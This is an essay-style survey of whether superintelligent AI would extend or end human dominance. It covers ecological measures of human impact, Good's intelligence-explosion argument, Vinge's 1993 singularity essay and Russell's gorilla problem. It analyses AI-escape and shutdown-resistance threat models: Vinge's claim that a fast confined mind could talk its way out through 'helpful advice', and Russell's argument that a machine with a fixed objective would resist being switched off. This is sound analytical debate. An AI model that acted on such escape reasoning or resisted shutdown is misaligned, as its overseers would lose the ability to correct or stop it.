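# Does Advanced AI Reduce or Entrench Human Technological Dominance? Singularity Visions and Their Critics

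## Human dominance, superintelligence and three meanings of control

Technological dominance is the ability of humans, through their tools, to shape the Earth and its other species more than these shape humanity. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have asked what would happen to this dominance if people built machines that think better than people do. Some expect a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, to end human dominance, while others expect it to greatly extend that dominance. Critics of both camps object that "humanity" has never held power as a single body, and that it matters more which humans would own and direct the machines.

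Much of this debate depends on the meaning of "singularity", a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to predict or direct. Authors define the term differently, and they also mean different things by "control".

### How much of the living world humans take

Ecologists have measured parts of human dominance, often using biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. Biomass roughly indicates how much food and space a group uses, which a head count would not, because it would count a mouse the same as an elephant. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), mammals on land and in the sea weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes in total. Humans make up 36 percent of that weight, their livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. Cattle alone outweigh people. Farmed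 pigs weigh as much as all whales, seals and dolphins together, and the world's dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals.

These numbers come from a 2023 census by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, which estimated that the remaining wild land mammals weigh 20 million tonnes in total, or about 2.5 kilograms for each person alive. That estimate is the least certain figure in the set, because the team had population reports for only about 6 percent of land mammal species (those that make up most of the mass) and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Santini, Berzaghi and Benítez-López objected, and instead multiplied the local densities measured by field biologists by each species' range. They got 55 million tonnes from 158 species alone.

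Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that biologists mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so the local densities they record tend to be high. Santini et al.'s method would put eastern grey kangaroos at twenty times the number of people in Australia, and blue wildebeest at ten times the experts' count. This seems a good answer. The disagreement also matters less than it appears to, because raising the estimate of wild mammal biomass from 20 million tonnes to 55 million raises the wild share of all mammal biomass only from 5 percent to about 8.

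The imbalance is fairly recent. In the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), Ron Milo's group estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 60 million now. Over the same period, the weight of humans rose by roughly 700 percent and that of domesticated animals by 400 percent, so people did more than replace wild animals tonne for tonne. Their dominance is technological in the sense that it relied on energy no wild population could reach. Our World in Data explains that people added this energy through fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, fast-growing crop varieties and cleared land.

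Biomass counts bodies. A second measure concerns the food supply on which nearly all land animals depend. Net primary production is the carbon that plants fix in a year, less what they burn to keep themselves alive. Human appropriation of it has two parts: the growth that people harvest (including what they lose or leave behind in harvesting) and the growth that never happens because people have converted the land, as when a car park stands where a forest would. The share is the sum of the two, divided by the growth there would be without any human land use. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, worked this out for 2020:

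(10.3 + 1.4) ÷ 62.3 = 19 percent, in billions of tonnes of carbon a year.

The share varies widely around the average. It is 68 percent on cropland, 36 percent in Europe as a whole and 14 percent in North America. Land can also be very heavily managed and still have a modest percentage. On the world's cropland the conversion term is negative, because fertiliser and irrigation make many fields grow more than wild vegetation would, and this extra growth offsets part of the harvest in the sum.

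Other published percentages differ. The Planetary Health Check, an annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, sets a safe limit of 10 percent. The Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) puts human use at 30 percent, whereas Globaïa, which built an interactive companion to the 2026 edition, lists 21 percent. Land use does not change that much in a year, so the drop very probably reflects a change in data or method. The gap between 21 and 19 percent may come from the baseline. The safe limit is set relative to plant growth in the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* puts that growth at 55 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and 11.7 billion tonnes is 21 percent of that.

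Humans take between about a fifth and nearly a third of what the land could grow, depending on the estimate. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* cites an estimate by Elhacham and colleagues that the mass of human-made objects passed that of all living things in 2020.

Still, humans can have an impact on this scale without controlling it. People depleted the great whales and have so far been unable to restore them. Governments banned commercial hunting about forty years ago, but the Weizmann Institute of Science reports that the populations have recovered only very partially. Much of what these measures record is unintended effects that nobody knows how to reverse.

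### Control over nature, over machines and over people

Writers who ask whether humans will "stay in charge" often conflate three kinds of control. Control over nature is humanity's collective power to shape the non-human world to its purposes. Control over machines is people's ability to direct, correct and stop the systems they build. Control over people is the power some humans hold over others, including through machines.

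The ecological figures concern only control over nature. If one company came to own every farm on Earth, or if software that nobody could switch off came to run them, the cattle would weigh the same as they do today and the fields would yield the same harvest.

All of these relations appear in discussions of present-day AI. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) mentions the fear that AI may end human control on Earth, and calls it more fundamental than the usual worries about a new technology. Many of his examples, though, concern people with power over other people: companies that gather data on their users and exploit their weaknesses to sell them things, states that watch whole populations, and political campaigns that steer voters. He also describes a small, everyday loss of control over machines. When a program that has learned from data turns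 down a credit card application or a request for bail, even an expert often cannot tell which pattern in the data the program used, which makes the decision hard to correct.

The relations can move in different directions, as a few simple outcomes show.

| Outcome | Control over nature | Control over machines | Control over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent tools serve people broadly | grows | kept | about as spread out as now |
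| A few owners command the machines | grows | kept, by those few | gathers in their hands |
| Machines provide for everyone, but nobody can redirect or stop them | seems to grow | lost | slips away from human rulers too |
| Machines pursue aims that conflict with human ones | lost | lost | passes to the machines |

In the second row, humanity's power over nature rises, but most humans have less say than before. An optimist who looks forward to cures and cheap energy and a pessimist who fears an oligarchy may both be describing this outcome.

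The third row is harder to classify. Forests, rivers and mines would serve human wants better than ever, but only while the machines' aims happened to match those wants. Whether this counts as human control over nature depends on whether control means getting what one wants or being able to change what happens. Dogs benefit greatly from the human economy, and together they weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, but nobody would say that they control it. If control means being able to change what happens, the growth in human control in the third row is only apparent.

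### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered this subject through Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, a year after von Neumann's death, Ulam wrote that they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

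In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved. The function 1/x, for example, grows without bound as x nears zero. An essential singularity is worse, because in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it has no limit there, finite or infinite. Both men would have known the technical meaning, but one remembered sentence is not enough to tell whether von Neumann intended it. The sentence is about the pace of technology in general and does not mention thinking machines or losing control to them.

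Those began with the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the argument that most later writers build on.

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
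4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

There is little to dispute in the first three steps, since the conclusion is almost contained in the definition. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which requires each round of improvement to make enough further improvement possible, but design problems may get harder faster than the designers get smarter.

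Whether AI self-improvement becomes an explosion depends partly on how many further improvements each one leads to. If the average is r, and all the improvements are the same size, one initial improvement yields a total of 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is 0.5, the total is 2 and the process dies out. If r is 0.9, the total is 10, which would be a great deal of progress but not an explosion. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until it meets physical limits or a shortage of chips or electricity. Good's premises do not determine r. The sum also leaves out time. If r were above 1 but rounds came ten years apart, progress would look like ordinary technological history.

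Sceptics have challenged the fourth step on several grounds. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, observed that improvement in any one technology tends to follow an S-curve, speeding up and then levelling off. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer and brain theorist, argued that computers can only get so big and fast, so self-improving machines would reach the same limit as other machines, only a bit sooner. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct; 29 percent said likely or quite likely, 21 percent about even, and 50 percent unlikely or quite unlikely. That poll predates today's AI systems, and it is better evidence of how divided the field was than of who was right. Good himself wrongly thought that an ultraintelligent machine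 would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

In the fifth step, Good made the whole benefit of such a machine conditional on people keeping control over it. They are to learn how to do this from the machine itself. A docile machine's advice would be trustworthy but hardly urgent, whereas people facing a machine that was not docile would need the advice badly and have no reason to believe it. Good's use of "us" also leaves out the control of some people by others, since a machine that is docile towards its owner need not be docile towards everyone else.

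### Accelerating change, the unpredictable future and the intelligence explosion

By the 2000s, people were using "the singularity" to mean several different things. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguished three meanings.

Accelerating change is the claim that progress speeds up because technology helps to build more technology, so people who expect the future to resemble the recent past underestimate future progress. The strong form of the claim adds that this acceleration follows a smooth curve, which can be used to predict when a given invention will arrive. Ray Kurzweil makes this kind of prediction when he dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045.

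The unpredictable future is the claim that people can't forecast what happens once much smarter minds exist, because working out what such a mind would do requires being about as smart. Yudkowsky called this idea the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and associated it with Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularized the word "singularity". The intelligence explosion is Good's loop, with r above 1.

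The mild forms of these ideas are compatible, which is probably why people mix them. Yudkowsky complained that the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's trends past the arrival of superhuman AI and describes the world decades later is forecasting what Vinge thought nobody could forecast. They are also assuming that progress keeps to its old curve after far better minds have taken over the work, which contradicts Good's argument.

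The evidence for each is different, too. A chart of rising computer speeds supports accelerating change but is weak evidence that AI systems will take over their own design. The consequences for control also differ. Technology could change too fast for courts and parliaments to keep up, even if owners kept full control of their machines. Unpredictability alone need not prevent people from controlling machines, since a chess player who cannot foresee a program's next move can still switch it off. An intelligence explosion is the case in which Good's proviso becomes pressing, because people would no longer be doing the design work and might not understand its results. When technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, their claim, and what would count as evidence against it, depended on which of these ideas they had in mind.

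## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the end of the human era

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would benefit people only if it stayed docile. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, thought none would stay docile for long. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

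Vinge makes several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. He argues that technology offers more than one way to make minds better than human ones, so at least one will probably work. Such minds will speed up all progress, including progress in making better minds. He also argues that competition will keep anyone from stopping this, and that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules will keep the resulting minds serving humans.

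### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge's first route is the familiar one, a computer that is "awake" and cleverer than any person. He added three others. A large computer network, together with its users, might become a superhuman mind. A person might become so closely linked to a computer that they would count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

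The first three routes depend on faster hardware, and Vinge based his timing largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous decades. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by both dates in a 2007 interview with Reason, *Superhuman Imagination*, but allowed that the event might never happen.

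The window roughly matches what specialists then believed about hardware. At a 1992 workshop organised by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years. A factor of ten billion takes 33 doublings, or 50 to 66 years, which would put parity between 2042 and 2058. The forecast therefore depended on how much computing a neuron does, which was still an open question. Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, and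 thought self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware well beyond the brain's, which makes 2030 look tight even on the majority's estimate.

Vinge gave the most practical attention to intelligence amplification, which means making humans more capable through computers, networks or implants instead of building separate minds. He thought this was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. In his view, someone building an artificial mind must first figure out what people are and then build a machine that is all of that. This reasoning is weaker now, because developers have since trained very capable AI systems on huge amounts of data without first working out what human thought is.

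Many of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, and people to have network access away from their desks. He also suggested using local networks to join groups of colleagues so closely that each group would work as a single organism. He thought the Internet was moving faster than anything else on his list and might produce the singularity first.

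Direct links to the brain were less likely to work. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding to a person's existing senses instead of using one of them would be far harder, and implanting a grid of electrodes in an adult brain would not be enough. Vinge suggested starting with animal embryos, so that the brain could grow around the connection.

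Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer approach, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it. By the end of his list, he no longer believed it was safer, and he found some of his suggestions a little scary.

### Why progress would run away

Vinge's argument centres on time, which Good's leaves out. He compared three ways of solving problems. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, where the failures die. Humans can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines would run the same kind of simulation much faster still, so the step from humans to machines could be as large as the step from animals to humans.

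Some of the resulting progress would go into making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. Suppose that the first round of improvement takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the last. The rounds then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so they all finish within four years, however many there are. Under steady exponential growth, by contrast, a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite at every date. Vinge called the runaway "exponential", but a singularity in the mathematical sense would come from the shrinking intervals. In practice the series would stop at some point, because a round would need something that thinking cannot speed up, such as a new chip factory or the result of a slow experiment.

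Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which people must discard their models of the future. He thought superhuman intelligence was enough to bring people to that point, even if nothing became infinite. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would ever properly absorb.

Vinge gave little support for his separate claim that the change would be fast. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collected comments from thirteen people, along with Vinge's responses. One complaint came from Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the debate. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), he observed that most people accept that enormous changes are possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge had acknowledged that the transition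 might be slower, but Hanson said this was no substitute for an analysis. Vinge answered, mostly by analogy with the past, that a very steep rise was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Hanson had the better of this exchange, because the comparison with evolution is a reason to expect faster progress but does not show whether the change would take a week or a century.

Vinge considered carefully how he might be wrong. His 1993 essay describes a world in which engineers can no longer automate the growing complexity of chip design, so hardware stops improving early in the 2000s and superhuman intelligence never emerges. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) develops a second version, the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers then see no use for faster chips, manufacturers slow down,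 and Moore's Law (the regular doubling of computing power) ends even though physics would allow it to continue. Unlike most prophecies, these scenarios describe symptoms that people could check for.

### Could governments stop it?

Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, he wrote, work towards the Singularity would continue, because each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage to whoever has it. A country that bans such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In the 2007 interview he made one exception, that governments could prevent the Singularity by blowing up the world.

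This resembles technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. But the force Vinge described is human rivalry, which people have sometimes restrained.

The clearest case against him is probably human cloning. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned cloning people, and no one has produced a confirmed human clone since. Biological weapons are a less clear case, because most states renounced them in a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. Nuclear weapons offer about as large a military advantage as any technology ever has, and many states could build them, but only nine have them.

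A defender of Vinge has a reply to each. A cloned baby gives no country an advantage in trade or war, so countries gave up little by banning it. The Soviet programme is the kind of cheating Vinge would have predicted. Nobody prevented the first nuclear weapons, and later treaties limited the number of owners. If superhuman intelligence followed that pattern, it would still be built, and a few states would control it. AI also differs from all of these because nearly every step towards superhuman intelligence is useful for something else. A government that wanted to stop short of it would have to decide which profitable software improvement to forbid. This is hardest with amplification, which Vinge thought developers were pursuing without recognising it.

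The reply is good but incomplete. Nuclear restraint has worked as well as it has partly because bomb fuel is hard to make and inspectors know what to look for. Vinge believed much of the work on AI could happen in ordinary university computer science departments, where inspectors couldn't follow it. The largest AI systems today need huge data centres and scarce chips, which are much easier to detect. That makes restraint more practical than he supposed, at least until someone learns to build comparable systems cheaply.

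One of Vinge's own examples also weakens his argument. In his 2007 talk, he complained that the price of launching a kilogram into low orbit had stayed at $5,000 to $10,000 since about 1980, even though he thought cheap access to space was essential to long-term human survival. No law had forbidden cheaper rockets. He blamed the way governments ran their space programmes, and proposed prizes and guaranteed purchases. Prices fell later, once private companies were flying reusable rockets. Institutions had pursued a widely wanted technology badly for decades, and it arrived once companies competed. Both sides can use this story, because Vinge's claim that it "will" happen has no date. Neither a forty-year delay nor the pauses that some AI companies made in 2026 can refute it.

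A delay could still matter a great deal for control. Vinge said he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and thought people were free to choose the initial conditions even if they could not be sure which nudge was right. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised building machines atom by atom, reached a similar position. According to Foresight International's review of his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, he held that people cannot slow technical change, so they must get better at foreseeing where it leads and steer it in safer directions.

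### Confinement and built-in rules

Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position, but he thought people could use them safely by physically confining them or binding them with rules. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", basing his case on a thought experiment rather than experimental evidence.

Vinge imagined a prisoner locked in a house with only a thin data link to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he said, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds of outside time.

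| Time outside | Time for the confined mind |
|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 5 minutes | 9.5 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

The main problem, beyond the masters being too slow to react to anything the prisoner did, is that people would build the machine for its advice, which is useful only if they act on it. A machine that could communicate nothing to them would be safe but worthless. Once the masters start following suggestions that the prisoner has had years to prepare, they can't check all of the consequences, which might include its escape.

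The speed advantage is smaller than it looks in the table, though, because the number of exchanges depends on how fast the masters reply. If they answer one message every five minutes, the prisoner gets fewer than a hundred answers in an eight-hour day. It has almost ten years to think about each one, but it cannot learn what its jailers are like, or what is in the next room, just by thinking longer. The masters could also run the machine more slowly.

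A bigger gap in the argument is that Vinge gave no reason in this passage why an artificial mind would want to escape. He asked readers to "imagine yourself" locked in a house, and most people who do so want to get out. Later in the essay he even suggested that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than a human one, since humans were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. The thought experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people should not rely on confinement to hold a much faster mind that wants to leave.

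Instead of confining the machine, its makers could build rules into its mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, where robots may not harm people and must obey them. Vinge's objection was that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version. This depends on his earlier claim about rivalry. If states or companies could agree to hold back the unfettered machines, the safe ones would not have to outcompete them. It also depends on how much less useful the rules make the machine, which Vinge did not estimate. If the difference were slight, the safe version might survive competition quite well.

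Vinge did find Asimov's dream attractive. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times your abilities that could grant your every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being.

The locked-house example concerns what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and he explained the difference with a dog. A dog's mind sped up a million times would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours, but it probably wouldn't arrive at a single human insight unless someone rewired it first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

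The line between weak and strong superhumanity is less clear than Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind suggests. Humans got from stone tools to quantum mechanics with very little change to their brains, because they could write things down and build on each other's work. A large group of fast human-like minds could do the same, and after a few weeks they might look strongly superhuman from outside. If Vinge is right that even weakly superhuman minds would escape, confining strongly superhuman ones is even more hopeless.

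### What would become of people

Vinge thought that Good had clearly foreseen the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison assumes that greater intelligence determines who serves whom, and it leaves out the fact that humans, unlike these animals, would have a role in designing the more intelligent being.

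Vinge thought human extinction was possible but might not be the scariest outcome. He drew an analogy with the different ways people treat animals. He considered some of the crude physical abuses implausible and worried instead about how minds might be used. A world run by superhuman minds would still have many jobs for minds of about human ability, inside devices or as parts of larger minds. Some of these workers might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none of them would be human by descent, yet they might be the nearest thing left to what people now call human.

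Vinge found some hope in the "Meta-Golden Rule," which he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, and he asked readers for help in his bibliography. The rule does not appear in Good's 1962 essay on the social effects of AI.

The ordinary golden rule has an obvious payoff, because the people you treat well can treat you well in return. Rabbits can't return the favor, and Vinge admitted that the payoff of the new rule was hard to state. One possible payoff depends on a chain in which humans are kind to animals in the hope that machines will be kind to humans, and the machines are kind because something more intelligent may one day judge them. But a machine that was sure nothing would ever surpass it would have no such reason to be kind, so the chain holds only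 if no mind can ever be sure of that. Vinge suggested, more modestly, that if people could follow the rule, that would be some evidence that minds can be kind to those who have no power over them. The human record so far is not encouraging, since most farm animals live in whatever conditions people find convenient.

In the happiest future Vinge could describe, humans would become their own successors by growing into superhuman minds. Those who preferred to stay as they were would receive "benign treatment", perhaps including the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. They would seem to command the machines and the natural world but would not actually control either.

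Vinge was disturbed by the effect on the idea of a self, and wrote that humanity's passing from centre stage was not in itself the problem. He thought a mind would have to grow to live forever, because otherwise after a few thousand years it would be more like a tape loop than a person, but a mind that grew might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. Superhuman minds would also be able to copy parts of themselves, merge them, and become larger or smaller to suit a problem. Ordinary ideas of good and evil assume separate, lasting minds that communicate slowly through speech and writing, so he doubted that those ideas would fit the new era at all.

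### Who would hold the power

Vinge's essay gives some attention to power among people, which critics often say singularity writing ignores. Vinge reported that an informal reviewer worried that amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He noted that tools for automating group decisions would, in politics, simply strengthen whoever made the rules. He repeated Drexler's remark that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. He also expected an ever smaller and more elite part of humanity to do the productive work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true.

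Yet Vinge followed up none of these, and two of them appear only in brackets. The reviewer's point about an elite ought to lead to questions about rich and poor, such as who could afford amplification and what they might do with it. Vinge instead discussed evolution and whether enhanced humans would be more vicious than machines built from scratch.

His other premises explain most of this. If nobody can keep a superhuman machine as a tool, an oligarch who builds one loses power along with everyone else. If the change is over within months, an elite that gains from the early stages will not enjoy its position for long. And if the future afterwards is unknowable, nobody can say who will rule it. During the 1998 debate, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years, and it would bring progress that people would find harder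 to understand than past advances. In *Singularity*, his exasperated reply, Hanson quoted Vinge as adding that the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted".

So politics remains a minor concern only if the machines escape control and do so quickly. Hanson's complaint about timing therefore applies here too. If the transition took thirty years and the machines mostly obeyed, the "sinister elite" would have decades to entrench itself, and Vinge's bracketed remarks would describe the most important part of the transition.

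In the 2007 interview, Reason reports, Vinge found it more plausible that governments would pervert the singularity than that they would block it. He said his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* showed how a government could use technology to create a new level of tyranny. But he also saw a reason for optimism, because a modern economy needs millions of happy and creative people. Rulers therefore have an interest in giving them at least the illusion of freedom, and the illusion may have to come very close to the real thing. This protection lasts only as long as the economy needs people, and Vinge's essay predicts that it will stop needing most of them. Drexler's remark is about what governments might do then.

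In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) took the same ideas in a more political direction. He wanted there eventually to be only one superintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations. His aim was to prevent conflict between rival machines, not to share power fairly among people. He imagined that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

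In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2005) of the University of Wisconsin started from the same contrast as Vinge, between the competitive motives humans inherited and the motives designers can choose for machines. He feared that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society, and with it the slow historical trend towards equality. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives so that the trend could continue. By Vinge's reasoning, such regulation would fail just as Asimov's rules would, because any country that ignored it would have more capable machines.

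## The gorilla comparison and whether greater intelligence brings dominance

In his remarks about rabbits and chimpanzees, Vinge assumed that the more intelligent beings end up in charge. Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this assumption into an explicit argument, which he calls the gorilla problem. According to an essay in the Taipei Times (2024), the name refers to the ancestors of today's gorillas, which happened to give rise to the human line about ten million years ago. Humans then developed much bigger brains, and the gorillas ended up on the margins. Russell asks, as The Next Web reports, whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines.

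The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent. (Strength can't be the reason, since gorillas are far stronger.)
2. In general, a much more intelligent kind of being will dominate a less intelligent one that shares its world.
3. People may build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
4. Those machines would then dominate people, and human survival would depend on what the machines were trying to do.

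Russell discussed the gorilla problem in a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). According to a written summary, TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he called intelligence "the single most important factor to control planet Earth".

The comparison with gorillas concerns what machines could do, and Russell explains separately why they might do it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he argued that a machine with almost any fixed objective will try to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Vinge's story of the prisoner in the locked house lacked this motive. Russell does not consider the outcome inevitable, though. He blames the usual way of designing AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it regardless,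 and he wants engineers to replace this approach.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, objected that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this is little comfort to animals that "survive only because we deign to allow it". The memory claim rests largely on one young chimpanzee, and some people who practised the same task caught up with him. Russell's reply to Kelly is still a good one, but if humans can dominate chimpanzees without being better at everything, it matters a lot which human abilities made that possible and whether "intelligence" is the right name for them.

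### One pair of species

Humans and chimpanzees are a single case, which is weak evidence for a general rule. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an internet forum, compares chimpanzees with leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but they do not control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The cleverest animal in a region doesn't usually control the local ecosystem either. If dominance rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees ought to have at least a little of it. It seems more likely that there is a threshold only humans have crossed. In that case, the gorilla comparison works only if there is another threshold between humans and machines, and nobody can tell from a single crossing whether there is.

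A reply to the post quotes David Chapman, whose book *Better without AI* makes a related objection from history. Chapman writes that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people were born cleverer. *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 to 300,000 years old, and people have farmed for only about the last 12,000 years, or 4 to 6 percent of that time.

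Chapman overstates the weakness of early humans. Long before farming, they cooked, made clothes and projectile weapons, settled every continent except Antarctica, and probably helped wipe out many of the large mammals there. No other ape did anything like this. But he is right about the later period, because human power has grown enormously over the past ten thousand years with very little change in human brains.

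### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Psychologists have two rival explanations of what sets humans apart, which can be tested by comparing small children with apes. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence, such as better memory and faster learning, in which case children should beat apes by a similar margin at everything. The other is that humans evolved special skills for learning from each other, in which case children too young for school should be far ahead of apes on social tasks but about level with them on physical ones.

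In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six. The children had been talking for about a year.

Everyone did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, choose the larger of two amounts, or reach something with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to follow the experimenter's gaze, work out what someone was trying and failing to do, or copy a solution they had just watched. The table shows the percentage of trials each group got right.

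| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social tasks. Much of that lead comes from social learning, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's average lead on the other two social scales is 20 points instead of 38, which is still large.

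The chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but their results differed on individual tasks. When they needed a stick to reach a reward, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of the children. The children did better on the other three causal tasks, such as using a noise to find a hidden reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledged that the special human ability might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They also considered the objection that humans had designed and run all the tests. They replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that having a human or an ape as a partner made a difference, and that the children had been shyer than the apes during testing.

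The results are strong evidence against the idea that humans are just apes with more of every ability, but they do not cover development after the age of two and a half. Adults are far better than any chimpanzee at physical reasoning, possibly because of what other people taught them, because their brains kept developing through childhood, or both.

### How learning from others adds up

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has the best-known account of how learning from others could make a species dominant. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural abilities appeared because natural selection favoured them, not "as a byproduct of intelligence". In his view, genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Once a group knew useful things, such as how to cook, children who learned well had an advantage, so evolution favoured better learners with bigger brains.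 These learners added to the group's knowledge, which made learning even more valuable.

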